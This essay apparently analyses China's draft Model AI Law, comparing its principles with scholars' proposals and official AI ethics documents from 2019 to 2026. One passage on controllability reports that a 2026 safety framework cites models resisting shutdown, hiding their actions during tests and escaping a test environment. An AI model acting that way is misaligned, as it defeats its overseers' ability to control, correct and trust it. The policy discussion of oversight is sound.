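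The argument is persuasive about the harm distrust causes, but trade-offs remain. Someone must still decide how much testing a hospital needs before it uses a diagnostic tool, and longer testing delays the benefits however much the public trusts the tool. Wang Yi proposes that regulators measure users' trust, partly through surveys, and relax supervision of companies that score well. This is risky because good advertising can lead people to trust an unsafe product. Wang Yi would also use complaints and third-party tests, which should count for more than the surveys.

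Wang Yi does not discuss the Model AI Law, so this comparison with Zhou's list is an inference. Under Wang Yi's scheme, transparency, explainability and fairness would become requirements for trustworthy algorithms, and accountability would come under the duties of the parties involved. Human control, which is on Zhou's list, would have the least clear place. Wang Yi divides the detailed rules into trustworthy algorithms, data, parties and governance, and none of these headings clearly includes a power to stop a running system.

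The two scholars are closer on liability. Citing Zhou's 2025 article, Wang Yi recommends presuming fault while a company designs and develops a system, and applying mainly strict liability, which requires no fault, once the system serves the public. Strict liability is harsher on companies than version 1.0, which only presumes fault. If Zhou does favour strict liability at that stage, the safe harbour in version 3.0 would have to be narrow to be consistent with it.

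In *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Zhejiang University's Sun Xiaoxia (2026) objects to building a law around a list of risks. Sun separates what a system can do (能) from how well it understands and judges (智), and asks whether both suit its task (事). Many dangers come from a mismatch, typically when a system acts effectively but judges badly. An opaque, highly autonomous model may be acceptable in a game but dangerous in a court.

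Regulators cannot observe judgement directly, so Sun would use substitutes such as reasoning, explanation, the ability to apply knowledge in a new field, and self-correction. The priorities would then vary by field:

- In justice and education, human judgement comes before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and military uses, capability and judgement must both meet safety standards.
- In finance and public administration, fairness, audits and due process come before efficiency.
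- In media and industry, efficiency can come first, within limits that protect copyright, truthfulness and workers.

Sun also accuses supporters of strict regulation of a conjunction fallacy, since several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is to occur. This is true but does little to support the conclusion, because a legislator can prepare for bias, privacy breaches and loss of control without expecting them all at once. The chance that *at least one* occurs is also at least as high as the chance of the most likely one. The case for matching rules to tasks is much stronger without this point.

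Sun does not mention Zhou or the Model AI Law, but the essay's approach could work alongside Zhou's principles, since Sun proposes matching as only one of the law's principles. It would mainly add an order of priority. Version 1.0 applies fairness and human control to every field without ranking them for each one, whereas Sun would put fairness ahead of efficiency in a loan decision. Sun's approach would also give the regulator another criterion for the negative list, namely whether a system's judgement is good enough for its task. Because models change so quickly, detailed tests of judgement would be better placed in regulations than in the statute.

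## How the principles compare with Chinese ethics documents and national policy

Some phrases in the Model AI Law's principles are official ethics policy in statutory form, but the list as a whole is not. Chinese officials were publishing lists of AI principles four years before version 1.0 appeared, and they have published more since. Zhou's team must have known the earlier lists well, because its project studied China's system of AI ethics review.

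### The documents and their legal force

The National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence published the first list, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, on 17 June 2019. The office that promotes China's national AI plan had created the committee, and drafting the principles was its main task for the year, according to the Chinese release notice. The eight headings are harmony and human-friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance (adjusting the rules as the technology changes). The principles are not binding, and although the committee asked everyone involved in AI to follow them, it set no penalties.

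The same committee issued its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on 25 September 2021, and the full text is in the science ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The norms contain six basic requirements and eighteen more specific ones, again without penalties. Article 24 allows agencies, companies and universities to write more detailed versions but does not require them to.

The norms cover research and development, supply, and use, which correspond to the Model AI Law's developer, provider and user. They also cover "management", meaning policymaking and supervision, so they apply to officials. Article 7 of the norms forbids improper use of official power. Articles 4 to 8 of the Model AI Law's version 1.0 contain no such requirement for the regulator.

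The next document carried more weight because it came from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. In March 2022 they published opinions on ethics in science and technology as a whole and ordered all regions and departments to implement them, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes in its translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), that the policy singles out AI, along with fields such as medicine, for particular scrutiny. However, the issuers gave the final version less authority than the draft, according to CSET's note on the earlier text, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*.

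In September 2023, a few weeks after version 1.0, ten bodies issued general trial measures on ethics review that repeat the five principles of 2022. CASS, Zhou's academy, was one of the ten. The academy is therefore close to official ethics policy, but this does not show that Zhou's team contributed to the measures.

The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is a diplomatic proposal to other countries, and no government has to accept its points. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs introduces them with the words "we would like to suggest".

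The AI Safety Governance Framework gives practical guidance to those who build, offer and use AI. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released it on 9 September 2024 to implement the Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) reports that the second version, released on 15 September 2025, introduced grades of risk. TC260 prepared the third and latest version, released on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the national cyberspace regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

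Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is not compulsory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. Wen added that a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

The ethics review measures of 2026 go further, because breaches can lead to penalties under existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the data protection law. The industry ministry and nine other departments adopted the measures on a trial basis on 20 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). According to the ministry's explanation of 10 April, the person in charge of an AI project covered by the measures applies to the organisation's ethics committee or to an outside service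 centre, which can approve the project, require changes or refuse it.

Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks

Article 40 of version 1.0 requires companies to follow national rules on ethics review, so if it were law today, it would refer to these measures. They would give the "people-centred" principle more substance than it had in 2023, although a committee inside the organisation proposing the project would conduct most reviews. The system is still new. The ministry began a pilot programme in May in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review,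 services* (2026).

### The wording side by side

All five ideas appear in most of these documents, but often under other headings or as part of another principle. Article numbers in the first column refer to version 1.0.

| Principle | 2019 Principles | 2021 Norms | 2022 Opinions | 2023 Initiative | Safety Framework 3.0 (2026) | 2026 review measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred (Art. 4) | "Harmony and Human-friendly" | "Enhance human welfare", including "people-centred" | "Enhance human welfare" | "People-centered approach" | "People-centred", in the preface | Human welfare |
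| Safety and controllability (Arts. 4 and 5) | "Safety and Controllability" | "Ensure controllability and trustworthiness" | "Reasonably control risks" | "Always remains under human control" | "Ensure safety"; "prevent loss of control" | Controllable and trustworthy |
| Fairness (Art. 8) | "Fairness and Justice" | "Promote fairness and justice" | "Uphold fairness and justice" | "Fairness and non-discrimination" | "Fair", as a general aim | Fairness and justice |
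| Transparency (Art. 6) | Part of "Safety and Controllability" | Article 12, on research and development | "Maintain openness and transparency" | "Explainability and predictability" | "Transparent", as a general aim | Transparent and explainable |
| Accountability (Art. 7) | "Shared Responsibility" | "Strengthen responsibility" | No heading | "Accountability mechanisms" | Safety duties for developers, providers and users | Traceable responsibility |

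### Why the headings differ

In 2019 the committee treated controllability mainly as an engineering property. It grouped controllability with safety and asked for systems that were more transparent, reliable and controllable, and easier to audit. The 2021 norms treat it as control that people can exercise, letting them choose whether to accept an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system at any time. The norms put robustness and resistance to interference in Article 12, among the rules for research and development.

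Version 1.0 also separates the two ideas, which is sensible because a system can work exactly as its developer intended and still leave nobody able to stop it. But Article 4 gives individuals less than the 2021 norms do. It requires that "humans" can supervise and control AI, which a company could satisfy with one trained employee, and it omits the right to refuse AI or stop using it. The "human autonomy" label in Zhou's outline of version 2.0 is closer to the norms, which promise people "full autonomous decision-making power".

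Official interest in control has grown since then. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), in the English text on AGORA, has four governance principles and mentions loss of human control only as a future risk, near the end of its risk list. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in the second version. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid what they had done during tests, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems.

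The 2026 review measures also treat control more broadly than version 1.0 does. In the Google translation in the blog b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), which is rough but clear enough on this point, reviewers should ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation. That question applies to every project under review, whereas version 1.0's takeover duty applies only to AI on the negative list.

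Before the Model AI Law, China's AI documents did not give **transparency** its own heading. The 2019 principles put it under safety and controllability, and the 2021 norms combine it with safety in Article 12. The 2022 opinions do have "maintain openness and transparency" (保持公开透明) as one of their five principles, as listed in China Daily's *每日一词∣科技伦理治理 governance over ethics in science and technology* (2022). But those principles cover all of science, and the heading does not mention explainability, which is a particular problem for AI. Version 1.0 was therefore early among Chinese texts in giving transparency and explainability a joint principle. The 2026 measures now do the same.

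**Privacy** has a separate heading in the 2019 and 2021 documents, but version 1.0 mentions it only in Article 14. This is probably because China had no general data protection law in 2019 but had one by 2023, so the drafters could leave the details to it. A separate heading would still have had a purpose, and the 2026 measures list privacy as one of six subjects for review. Someone who reads only version 1.0's principles could easily underestimate how much Chinese AI policy concerns personal data.

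As one would expect when ethics becomes statute, the Model AI Law makes the 2019 text's fairness principle stricter and its accountability principle narrower. Under the 2019 text, developers should remove prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible", whereas Article 8 bans unreasonable differential treatment outright. The 2019 principle of "shared responsibility" includes a general sense of social duty, which Article 7 drops. But Article 8 protects vulnerable people less than the 2021 norms, which require AI suppliers to offer them an alternative where they need one. Article 8 requires only that companies consider their needs.

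### Testing for influence

The Global Initiative came two months after version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, so it cannot have influenced that version. It could have influenced versions 2.0 and 3.0, but the shared slogans "people-centred" and "intelligence for good" would not prove it, since version 1.0 already used them.

The Initiative is also an example of direct borrowing, in this case from the Chinese principles of 2019. In Chinese, both documents use the same wording to make the common welfare of humanity the goal of AI, with public safety and respect for people's rights and interests as preconditions. The official English versions obscure this match because the 2019 translators wrote "human rights" where the foreign ministry later wrote "the rights and interests of humanity". The Initiative's passage on bias follows the 2019 text almost as closely, covering data collection, algorithm design,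 technology development and products in the same order.

Articles 4 to 8 of version 1.0 share ideas and short phrases with the 2019 and 2021 ethics documents, but no long passages of matching text. The drafters therefore probably knew those documents and wrote their own principles.

The list itself is weak evidence of which sources the drafters used. So many documents contain similar principles that they could have taken the list from any of them, or from none. UNESCO's *人工智能伦理问题建议书* (2021) ("Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), which is voluntary for member states, has separate headings for human oversight, safety and security, fairness, transparency and explainability, and accountability. This arrangement is closer to version 1.0's than that of either earlier Chinese list. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI cover the same topics and call for a "human-centric"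 approach.

The same words can also lead to different rules. UNESCO bases its principles on human rights and says governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Version 1.0 has no such ban, and Article 4 mentions human welfare but not rights, although the 2021 norms do call for respect for human rights. In Chinese practice, welfare can include political stability. In its introduction to the 2025 draft of the review measures, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET says the committees' job is to confirm that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the "Communist Party-led social order". An official who interpreted "people-centred" this way could reach conclusions UNESCO would reject.

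"Intelligence for good" (智能向善) is better evidence of Chinese policy language, because it is an official slogan rather than a term a lawyer would need. The 2022 opinions use the similar phrase "technology for good" (科技向善). The exact phrase in Article 4 appears in the Initiative soon afterwards, so it was probably already in circulation. A statute containing this 2023 slogan would already look slightly dated, because by 2026 the framework's preface used 向上向善, roughly "striving upward and for good", and a Xinhua commentary in July used the same phrase about science in general.

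The clearest borrowing is in Article 3 of the Model AI Law, which calls for coordinating development and security, promoting innovation while governing by law, and "inclusive and prudent" regulation. China's interim measures on generative AI, which the cyberspace regulator and six other departments issued in July 2023, have the same three elements in the same order, also in Article 3. The main change is to the first element, because the measures give development and security "equal emphasis" rather than calling for their coordination. Version 1.0 of the model law came out a month after the measures, and the similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

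Article 15 links the Model AI Law to national policy more explicitly by committing the state to carrying out the Next Generation AI Development Plan. The 2021 norms also cite that plan as one they implement. The law and the ethics documents therefore share a policy source, which would explain some of the resemblance even if the drafters had copied nothing from the norms.

Officials still use the language of Article 3. In July 2026, Jiang Yi of the state planning commission promised to speed up work on the AI law, coordinate development and security, and keep a "dynamic balance" between them, according to the industry weekly *网信产业动态周报*. This language will very probably appear near the start of any official AI law. Its appearance would be poor evidence that legislators took it from Zhou, because both would have taken it from the same source.
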